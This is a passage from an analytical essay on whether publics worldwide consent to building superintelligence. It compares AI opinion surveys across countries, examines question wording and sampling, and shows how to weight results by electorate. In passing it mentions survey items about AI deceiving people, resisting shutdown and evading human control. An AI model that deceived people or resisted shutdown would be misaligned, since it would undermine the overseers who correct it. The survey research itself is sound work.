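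Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them without declaring them void. This is a good defence of a document that people can amend, but it would not justify using the first stage to end a ban, because the people left out of that stage could not reverse the decision once a superintelligence existed. The first stage could still show which questions people in different regions think should be put to a worldwide vote.

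## Reading surveys that compare countries' attitudes to AI

Most of the international evidence on public opinion comes from surveys about AI in general rather than superintelligence. News reports often say these surveys show that Asia is optimistic about AI and the West is worried. If that were true, it could decide a global vote on superintelligence, because Asia has nearly three fifths of the world's people and the West only about an eighth.

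Four organisations published large comparisons in 2026, and each asked a different question.

- The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.
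- Gallup added questions about AI to its World Poll, which usually interviews about 1,000 people per country by phone or face to face. In September it published results for 37 countries, out of more than 140 that it plans to cover. It asked separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI made people feel happy, sad, worried and so on.
- The French polling company Ipsos ran its yearly AI Monitor in 32 countries, mostly online. People say whether they agree with a series of statements, for example that products and services using AI make them nervous, or that they make them excited.
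- Public First, a British research company, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in a study published in June. It asked whether AI would make society better or worse, as GZERO Media (2026) reports.

### What people in each country answered

Pew also asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, and *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the full results. The survey covered 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans. Interviewers phoned people in most of the richer countries and visited them in ten others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The table's "no answer" column is 100 minus the percentages for the three answers, so rounding can move it by a point.

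| Country (2025) | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer | Had heard at least a little about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 95% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 90% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 1% | 92% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 54% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 96% |
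| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 89% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 61% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 46% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 78% |

People who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any of the 25 countries. They outnumbered the mainly concerned only in South Korea and Israel. In Israel, 29% were mainly excited and 21% were mainly concerned.

TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in the median country in the 2026 survey, 37% of people were mainly concerned about AI, up from 34% in the earlier survey. The survey had grown from 25 countries to 37, so this rise doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The American figures are easier to compare over time. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% of Americans were mainly concerned in 2021, 38%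 in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The share has stayed within two points of 52% since then, so nearly all of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release.

News summaries of the 2026 results disagree about which countries have more people who are mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. TechSpot names only Israel. The Russian news agency АПН's summary, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), adds Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. South Korea would fit the 2025 results. Bangladesh is an odd case because the agency says only 10% of people there were mainly excited. Even fewer must have been mainly concerned, so at least 80% had evenly mixed feelings or gave no answer, and it would be a stretch to call that optimism.

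China was not among Pew's 25 countries. The best available figures for China come from a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about AI. Ipsos gave Stanford the figures for China and may not have published them itself. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of them were nervous about it. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries. More than 80% of Chinese respondents also expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but people who dread AI could expect this too.

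### Testing the claim about Asia and the West

Two surveys give some support to the idea that attitudes to AI differ by region. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America were more likely on average to think AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous. Public First found the most negative views in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive country, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

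Japan doesn't fit, because its answers in Pew's 2025 survey were almost the same as Germany's, with no figure more than two points apart. Japanese people were much less worried than Americans, but so were Germans, and a larger share of Swedes were excited than of Japanese or Germans. Indonesia fits only in some surveys. Indonesians were among the most excited in the Ipsos survey, but Pew found more than twice as many of them mainly concerned as mainly excited, and slightly more concern in Indonesia than in Germany.

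South Korea had the least concerned public of any country surveyed in 2025. A year later, 76% of South Koreans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, a share that only Australia matched. According to АПН, 54% also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest figure of any country surveyed. South Koreans seem to expect serious economic harm from AI without being mainly worried about it, so their low level of concern is poor evidence that they expect good results.

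India's figures need careful reading for two reasons. First, opinion there is changing. The share of Indians who told Ipsos that AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country, while the share who were excited rose by only two. Second, 26% of Indians gave no answer in Pew's survey. Among those who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, much closer to Japan's figure than the 19% in the table.

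In Africa, Pew found less concern about AI than in the United States but not much enthusiasm. In 2025, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited in Nigeria (24% to 20%), Kenya (31% to 17%) and South Africa (30% to 18%). In 2026, Nigeria was the only one of 37 countries where more people expected job gains from AI than job losses (27% to 26%). Nigerians are therefore divided about AI, and they stand out as optimists mainly because so many people elsewhere are pessimistic.

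The surveys conflict most clearly on Brazil. Public First ranks it among the most positive countries, but 52% of Brazilians in Pew's 2026 survey were mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in the United States. Both results may be right, because a person can believe that AI will improve society and still feel uneasy about its spread. But someone could cite a respectable survey to report either that Brazilians favour AI or that they fear it.

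Western countries also differ. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of respondents in Italy and 47% in Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 31% in Sweden. The English-speaking countries are more alike, with the United States, Australia and Canada all at 45% or higher. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes the Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell, who places Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Ireland near the top for worry, along with the Netherlands and Malta. He had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

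The gap between countries also changes over time. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who told Ipsos that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China.

### Why Gallup and Pew seem to clash

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents optimism as the normal view. Six days earlier, Pew had published results in which concern led nearly everywhere.

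The answer options explain part of this. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac University asked by phone whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. The positive share was nearly four times as high in the Quinnipiac survey as in Pew's, in the same country and year, though the questions also differed in other ways.

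All five surveys found that more Americans held negative views than positive ones, so the wording changes only the size of that gap. In a more evenly divided country, the wording could also change which view is more common.

In late 2025, Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain and asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried. Many would not choose, Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African businessman was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his fifteenth employee, but also feared that AI would kill us. Gallup then dropped the single choice and used yes-or-no questions, which let people report both good and bad feelings.

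Allowing people to report mixed feelings is not enough by itself to reverse a result. Take an imaginary country that matches Pew's 2025 medians, with 16% mainly excited, 34% mainly concerned and 42% equally both. If a survey asked about good and bad feelings separately, the 42% would report both, and negative feelings would still lead by 76% to 58%. For positive feelings to lead, at least 19 of the 34 points who are mainly concerned would also have to report a good feeling, even if nobody who is mainly excited reported a bad one. That is possible, since "more concerned than excited" doesn't mean "not excited at all", but it would be a large effect for one difference in survey design.

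The pollsters also counted different people. Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the remaining questions for those who have not. A median of 81% had heard of it, so in a typical country Gallup did not record how about a fifth of adults feel about AI. Pew's 2025 results include many people who had not heard of it. In Indonesia, 95% answered the question about excitement and concern, but only 54% said they had heard even a little about AI, so at least 41% gave an opinion on something they hadn't reported hearing of. The same calculation gives at least 28% in India and 43% in Kenya.

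Leaving out people who have never heard of AI probably makes Gallup's results more positive. In many countries, people who know more about AI are more often excited by it. In South Korea, for example, Pew Research Center found that 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Pollsters can defend either leaving these people out or including them. An opinion about an unfamiliar technology may not mean much, but people who have never heard of AI have as strong a claim to be counted as anyone else.

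The surveys also ask people to judge different things. Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, which draws attention to change, while Gallup asks how AI makes people feel. Gallup defines AI by naming familiar tools and uses, such as writing text or answering questions, because an abstract definition confused people in its test interviews. Most of them took AI to mean chatbots anyway. Naming a helpful product just before asking how AI makes people feel may well produce more positive answers.

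The two organisations agree much more on how countries compare. The United States is one of the most negative countries in both organisations' surveys, and Canada and Britain are more worried than most. These rankings can help identify where opposition would be strongest. They are little help in deciding whether a public has consented, because consent requires a certain share of people to say yes, and the share who do depends on how the question is worded.

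Ipsos also avoids a forced choice. In 2025, 59% of its respondents said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said AI made them nervous, up two or three points. A newspaper could truthfully report either rise on its own. In the 2026 survey, excitement and nervousness were nearly level, and often the same people felt both. When surveys use agree-or-disagree statements, some people tend to agree with whatever they are shown. This habit is more common in some countries than in others, so it can look like a difference of opinion between them.

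### People whom online surveys miss

Roser left out polls that recruit from online panels anyone can join. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random and found 3%. If careless or dishonest answers can distort an opt-in poll this much in a country where almost everyone is online, opt-in polls in countries with few internet users deserve even more suspicion.

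The AI Index reports a survey in which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries. More than 80% of workers in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Yet the AI Index's data on whole populations show that people use AI more in richer countries. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the Nigerian sample was much more urban and better educated than Nigeria's population. Differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but people who are online may still differ from people of the same age and education who are not.

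The possible error is large. Suppose an online poll in Indonesia found 70% in favour of AI, but missed exactly the 43% of Indonesians who told Pew they had heard nothing about AI. True support would be 40% if everyone in the missing group were opposed, and 83% if they were all in favour. Neither extreme is likely, but the poll alone can't show whether most Indonesians are in favour.

This may explain why Indonesians appear enthusiastic about AI in Ipsos's survey and wary in Pew's. It can't be the only reason, because the questions also differ. Nobody seems to have asked an online sample and a face-to-face sample in Indonesia the same question at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the samples and how much from the questions.

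Visiting people at home reaches more of them but doesn't guarantee an answer. Pew notes that in several countries people who spent less time online were less likely to answer the question about concern and excitement. A fifth of Nigerians and a quarter of Indians gave no answer in 2025, so the results leave out their views. An interviewer's presence may also make some people more polite about a technology that their government promotes. People in China, where Ipsos surveys online, have stronger reasons to be careful about what they say.

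### What might explain the differences

Income is the most common explanation for differences between countries. Lippert (2026) reports in Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. The gap was modest in 2025, when the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones, or 37% and 34% if people who gave no answer are left out. People in the middle-income countries were no more enthusiastic, as the median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups.

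Income also leaves a lot unexplained, since Israel, Japan and South Korea are rich but fairly unworried, while Brazil is much poorer but as worried as the United States. Rich and poor countries differ more on jobs, but TechSpot's account suggests that part of this gap arises because some people are unsure. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer people were more often unsure. Across the 37 countries, a median of 25% were unsure how AI would affect jobs.

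According to GZERO Media, optimism in developing countries is often linked to expectations that AI will bring growth and opportunity. It is plausible that these expectations create the optimism, but the reverse may also be true, because people who already like AI will expect good things from it. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by only one point. If economic expectations strongly drove people's feelings about AI, concern should have risen more.

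Familiarity with AI goes with more favorable attitudes among individuals, but not among countries. Gallup found that people who used AI more usually trusted it more and felt better about it, and Pew found more excitement among people who were online almost constantly. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup doesn't know whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether comfortable people choose to use it. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 data, awareness of AI rises steeply with national income, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI also tend to have more people who are mainly concerned about it, but that correlation is about 0.36, weak enough to be due to chance.

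He also suggested that a country's general mood could affect the answers. People in Egypt and Palestine may have been anxious for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, though Gallup's data can't separate that anxiety from anxiety about AI. In Palestine, which is at war, general anxiety probably affected the answers.

The evidence for trust in government as an explanation is somewhat better, because it fits comparisons both between and within countries. In 2025, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Only 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks did, and concern about AI was at least 15 points higher in those two countries than in the other three. These five countries exaggerate the pattern because Poushter and colleagues singled them out as examples. But the researchers also found that people who are more enthusiastic about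 AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

Differences between American parties fit the same pattern. In 2025, with a Republican president in office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. In 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI. The 7-point gap in concern is much smaller than the 18-point gap in trust, so trust can be only part of the explanation.

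Trust is hard to measure, too. Ipsos asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly and found that 31% of Americans did, the lowest share of any country it surveyed and 13 points below Pew's figure. Enthusiasm for AI could also lead people to trust whoever is in charge of it. If trust does come first, some of the goodwill towards AI in India and Indonesia depends on people believing that their own government can control it, but those governments have no such control over a superintelligence built in California.

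## Finding out what each public thinks of superintelligence itself

People can use AI every week and still object to the direction its developers are taking. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of the British public uses AI weekly despite worries about privacy and trust. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research something by March 2026, up from 37% in April 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good also rose, from 44% in April 2025 (Future of Life Institute) to 53% in September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

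Using AI products is consistent with not wanting superintelligence. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, and most of the benefit and annoyance falls on the person who chose it, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. A billion users are therefore evidence that AI products are useful, but hardly any evidence that those users want superintelligence.

### What a question has to name

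A pollster who wants to know whether a public consents to superintelligence must describe it, because "AI" makes most people think of chatbots. The pollster must also specify the decision, such as permitting development at home, lifting an international ban or authorising one project. People need to know what the safety evidence is, who would run the system and what happens if they refuse.

A poll question about refusing to build superintelligence is hard to word fairly because of the rivalry between the United States and China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. It also found that 36% thought China was ahead and 12% thought the United States was. If a question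 doesn't mention China, some Americans will assume that China stops too, and others will assume that it keeps building. An international ban would require China to stop, so a question about one should say that.

A question about lifting a ban might therefore read: "An international ban prevents every country from building AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Most independent scientists now agree that the following project would stay under human control. Should the ban be lifted for this project, or should it stay?" The pollster would then describe the project, its owners and the remaining risk, and include "don't know" among the answers. No pollster appears to have asked anything this specific. Existing polls cover what should happen now, when there is no ban.

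### How American answers move with the wording

FLI's poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 comes fairly close to measuring opinion of superintelligence itself. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, shows that respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave examples, named companies that intend to build such systems, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

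The 64% whom FLI counts as not "bought in" are the 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed and the about 34% who would allow it only once it is proven safe and controllable. Another 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

FLI correctly presents the 64% as a rejection of the current course, but the same answers also suggest how opinion might change once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The 34% would then have what they asked for. Together with the 16% who already accept development, they make 50%, and the ambiguous group could raise this to 66%. So if people meant what they said and believed the scientists, between half and just under two thirds of the American public would be in favour.

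Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% did not support superintelligence, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. The quiz included AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so anyone who had followed the alarming news would have scored well. The result therefore does not show that learning about AI turns people against superintelligence. People who described their own knowledge as advanced were more open to unrestricted development.

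A year later the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters a blunter question. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion.

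The AI Policy Institute, an American research group, instead kept the wording of the ban the same and varied the alternative. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. The institute concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry.

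The 66% who preferred standards to a ban were not agreeing to superintelligence, though that is a sensible reading of the result. According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the exact questions, the ban would have temporarily outlawed any AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", including a slightly better chatbot. The standards would have required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Therefore, at least 48% of the sample chose standards over a ban and also wanted companies to delay building smarter-than-human AI.

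Three more polls followed in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 adults whether AI was "good enough" and development should pause, or whether it should continue because of the benefits (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing development and stopping it until safety can be evaluated. CBS found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*).

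| Proposal | Alternative | For the proposal | For the alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down (two more options offered) | 30% | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause, because AI is good enough | Continue, because of the benefits | 48% | 31% | The Express Tribune |
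| The same ban as in the first row | No regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | None (people rated the pause by itself) | 64% | – | Future of Life Institute |
| Build no AI smarter than humans until companies demonstrate control | Disagree | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |

Support for some kind of halt ranges from 21% to 82%, so campaigners and companies can each cite an accurate figure that suits them. Most of the variation depends on whether respondents can choose something milder. Less than a third support a halt when "slow down" or "standards" is available, compared with about half or more when there is no moderate option. The condition attached to a halt also matters, since "until they can demonstrate they can control them" is hard to oppose, and people's tendency to agree with statements may have added a few points.

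Some results barely change between polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held that view in February 2026. In the autumn, 64% did in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, while 19% said the pace was about right. In the later poll, 27% said it was about right. People who think AI is going too fast seem sure of their view, and the extra support for the current pace may come from people who would rather have said they weren't sure.

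Existing polls also can't show how Americans would vote once a ban was in force, because people often prefer the arrangement they already have. After ten years under a ban, someone who now thinks it goes too far might see no reason to end it.

### Britain, and publics that nobody seems to have asked

Britain is the only other country with a clear published question on prohibition. YouGov interviewed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence. The word "quick" probably explains much of the difference, because people can oppose rapid development without opposing superintelligence itself.

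These figures are also nearly two years old, and opposition may have risen since then. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in September 2026. Many people may not have known what they were being asked to stop. In 2024, 40% of British adults said they were unaware that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence, and only 21% thought trying was a good idea.

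Pollsters elsewhere have mostly asked how people feel about superintelligence. *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database by the research group Ready Research, collects 1,785 survey questions about AI from 50 countries and sorts them by subject. By August 2025, it listed questions from ten countries about worry over superintelligence and loss of control, from two about a six-month pause, and from only one about banning superintelligence. The database is incomplete, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by gaps in the collection.

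| Public | Share of the world's people | Closest published question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | Whether to build, pause or ban superintelligence |
| Britain | 1% | Whether to prohibit AI smarter than humans |
| China | 17% | Whether to pause large AI systems for six months |
| India | 18% | Apparently none on a pause, a ban or superintelligence |
| The EU's 27 countries | 5% | Apparently none |
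| Japan | 1% | Apparently none |
| All other countries | 53% | Few if any |

The last row includes Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia and Mexico, each with more than 100 million people. None of them seems to have a national poll on whether superintelligence should go ahead. The American and British polls together represent 5% of the world's population, in two rich English-speaking countries where people worry about AI more than in most others.

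Some of the missing publics have answered related questions. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, a British government body commissioned a poll in nine countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports widespread support for safety testing. But someone who supports testing might want superintelligence to go ahead if it passes the tests, or might never want it.

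Pollsters could fill many of these gaps quickly. Public First's 15-country survey in June included India, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico. GZERO Media reports that just over a third of respondents named the development of AI as a leading worry for the next five years. The firm could ask people in the same countries what it asked Americans about a pause.

### Chinese opinion on a pause

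In 2023 the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research organisation led by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked people in China about "pausing giant AI experiments", the subject of an open letter FLI had published that March. According to Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If nobody gave both answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause. More than 90% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

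In April 2024, Corvino and Li ran their own survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. Asked whether large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months, 35% agreed and 43% disagreed. In American polls a year earlier, between 51% and 61% supported a pause and no more than 25% opposed one.

One reason for the students' lack of alarm was that only 17% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% rejected the idea, though half expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day. Even so, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

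These surveys are out of date, since hundreds of millions of people have now used models stronger than GPT-4, which the proposed pause would have stopped. Elite students are also a poor guide to the views of China's 1.4 billion people, as Corvino and Li acknowledge. No later survey seems to have asked people in China about a pause, and no survey from any date seems to have asked them whether superintelligence should be built. The newer Chinese figures measure excitement about AI in general, so they don't show whether people support superintelligence.

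### When people may be afraid to answer

Corvino and Li's respondents had to give their IDs on WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China uses, to receive payment. An ID can be used to identify a person. The researchers acknowledge that fear of the state may have led some students to give acceptable answers, and that they had no good way to control for this.

List experiments can reduce this problem. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, and the other reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should not build superintelligence even if the government wants to". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, which usually hides which ones they accept. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% agree with the sensitive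 statement. Researchers can compare this estimate with answers to a direct question. Anyone who agrees with all five statements still reveals their view on the sensitive one, so researchers should choose harmless statements that few people would accept all together.

In China, such experiments have found that many people hide their political views. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that direct questions in an online survey overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in 2024 that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Critics point out that people tend to undercount on longer lists, which would exaggerate the gap. Researchers can correct for this by adding an obviously false statement to the shorter list,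 so that both are the same length.

If a direct poll found 65% of people in China in favour of superintelligence, concealment on that scale would put true support at 40%. But people have less reason to hide their views on AI than their views on the Party. More than a third of the students supported a pause even though the Party's leadership treats AI as critical to modernising China. Their government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, yet the students chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the top risk of AI more often than any other, which they probably would not have done if they were badly frightened.

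In 2024 a pause was a foreign proposal, and an ordinary Chinese student could disagree with the government about it without seeming disloyal. That could change quickly if Beijing signed a treaty or announced its own superintelligence project, because the same question would then become a test of loyalty. A question about letting a worldwide majority overrule China would be sensitive from the start.

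List experiments also need many more respondents than direct questions. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups, the margin of error is typically about 12 percentage points, compared with three for a direct question. Reducing it to three points would take about 17,000 respondents. It would be cheaper to ask everyone directly and run a list experiment on a few thousand of them. This would detect a 25-point gap between the two results but could easily miss a five-point gap.

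### One questionnaire in rival countries

Pollsters can ask people in China and the West the same difficult questions about AI. In *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, Jungherr (2026) describes a survey he ran with Adrian Rauchfleisch and Antonia Schlude in January 2026. Ipsos interviewed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. The subjects included AI in policing and in war, which are at least as sensitive for a government as superintelligence.

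The researchers described six military uses of AI, rather than only asking whether people liked military AI. The uses differed in whether the AI was directly involved in killing and in how much it decided without a human. A superintelligence survey could vary the safety evidence and the owner of the project in the same way. The survey went ahead in China, but that does not show that people there answered frankly. The same questionnaire could include a list experiment to help check this.

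The nine countries have about a quarter of the world's people. They include all four countries where a developer at or near the frontier has its head office, so a single survey of this size could provide the first comparable answers from the publics of host countries. It would not cover India, and it would barely cover small nations, since Finland is the only one of the nine with fewer than 20 million people.

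## Computing the result for each electorate from the same answers

A nine-country survey on superintelligence would produce nine percentages. Combining them into one result takes simple arithmetic and a few choices, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check a claim about what "the world" wants.

1. Choose one question, and decide in advance which answers count as a yes.
2. List the countries in each electorate, including those where nobody ran the survey.
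3. Take each country's share in favour, out of everyone interviewed and not only those who gave an opinion.
4. Look up each country's adult population in the United Nations' estimates.
5. Apply the electorate's rule, which may be a majority in every country, a majority in the host countries (pooled or one by one), or a majority of all adults together.
6. Report coverage, the share of the electorate's people who live in surveyed countries, next to the result.

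For the global electorate, step 5 uses the population-weighted share. If s<sub>i</sub> is the share in favour in country i and a<sub>i</sub> is its number of adults, then:

Population-weighted share = Σ (s<sub>i</sub> × a<sub>i</sub>) ÷ Σ a<sub>i</sub>

The country average is the sum of the countries' shares divided by the number of countries. The country median is the middle share when the countries are ranked by share.

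Adult populations are the right weights because these surveys interview only adults, but they give countries with young populations less influence than total populations would. Nigeria has nearly 3% of the world's people but only about 2% of its adults. For anyone who thinks parents also answer for their children, total populations are the right weights. The number of interviews is never the right weight. Americans gave 15% of the interviews in Pew's 2025 survey, though they are only about a tenth of the adults in the 25 countries it covered.

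### Ten countries and one borrowed question

No pollster has asked about lifting a ban on superintelligence, so this example uses Pew's 2025 question about AI in daily life. That question is the most convenient because Poushter and colleagues published the full answers and used face-to-face interviews in several poorer countries. In this example, people who were more excited than concerned, or equally excited and concerned, count as in favour. People who were more concerned than excited, or who gave no answer, count as not in favour, in line with FLI's default.

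This is only a proxy for consent, since someone in Jakarta with mixed feelings about chatbots has not agreed to superintelligence. It is also a generous proxy, because it counts people with mixed feelings. If only the mainly excited counted, the weighted share would be 15% and no country in the table would exceed 22%.

| Country | Adults (millions, approximate) | In favour | Adults in favour (millions) | No answer |
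|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,040 | 55% | 572 | 26% |
| United States | 270 | 48% | 130 | 2% |
| Indonesia | 205 | 63% | 129 | 5% |
| Brazil | 160 | 47% | 75 | 5% |
| Nigeria | 120 | 56% | 67 | 20% |
| Japan | 105 | 71% | 75 | 1% |
| Germany | 70 | 70% | 49 | 1% |
| Britain | 55 | 59% | 32 | 2% |
| France | 55 | 64% | 35 | 1% |
| South Korea | 45 | 83% | 37 | 1% |
| All ten | 2,125 | 57% | 1,201 | – |

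The world has about 5.9 billion adults, so these ten countries account for 36% of them. With a threshold of one half, the same answers give a different result for each electorate.

| Electorate | Result |
|---|---|
| Every country | No, because the United States and Brazil lack a majority |
| Hosts one by one (United States and China) | No, because the United States lacks a majority, whatever people in China think |
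| Hosts pooled (United States and China) | Unknown, but yes if just over half of people in China are in favour |
| Global | Unknown, with 57% in favour where Pew asked |

Two of the results do not depend on China, which Pew did not survey, because one refusal decides the outcome under a rule that requires unanimity. To establish a yes, pollsters would have to survey every country on the list. But the refusals are narrow. Brazil's 47% comes from roughly a thousand interviews, too few to rule out a true figure of 51%. The American figure comes from 5,023 people and has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the United States probably does fall slightly short.

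### Averages and medians in the headlines

For the ten countries in the table, the country average is 62% and the median is 61%, compared with a weighted share of 57%. The weighted share is lower because India, with nearly half the adults, is less favourable than most of the others.

Neither Pew nor Ipsos weights its headline figures by population. The Pew report, by Poushter and colleagues, gives medians across countries. Its three headline figures for concern and excitement add up to only 92%, partly because some people gave no answer. The three medians can also come from three different countries, so their sum doesn't describe any one public. Ipsos gives results "on average across 32 countries", counting each country equally whatever its size.

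Both are sensible ways to describe a typical country, but the result becomes misleading when someone else calls it global. Stanford HAI's AI Index, for example, gives a "global average" of 54% for trust in one's own government to regulate AI, another figure it took from Ipsos. Such an average gives Singapore's 81% as much weight as India's answer, though India has about 200 times as many adults.

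If support in India fell from 55% to 20%, with 364 million people changing their minds, the weighted share would drop to 39% and the average to 58%, while the median would stay at 61%. Weighting also changed the verdict in real data, for the bare idea of a world government in Ghassim and Pauli's survey.

A median above 50% means that at least half of the surveyed countries have a majority in favour, which is close to what a vote of states would need. If every country must consent, the relevant figure is the lowest country's result, and hardly any press releases mention it.

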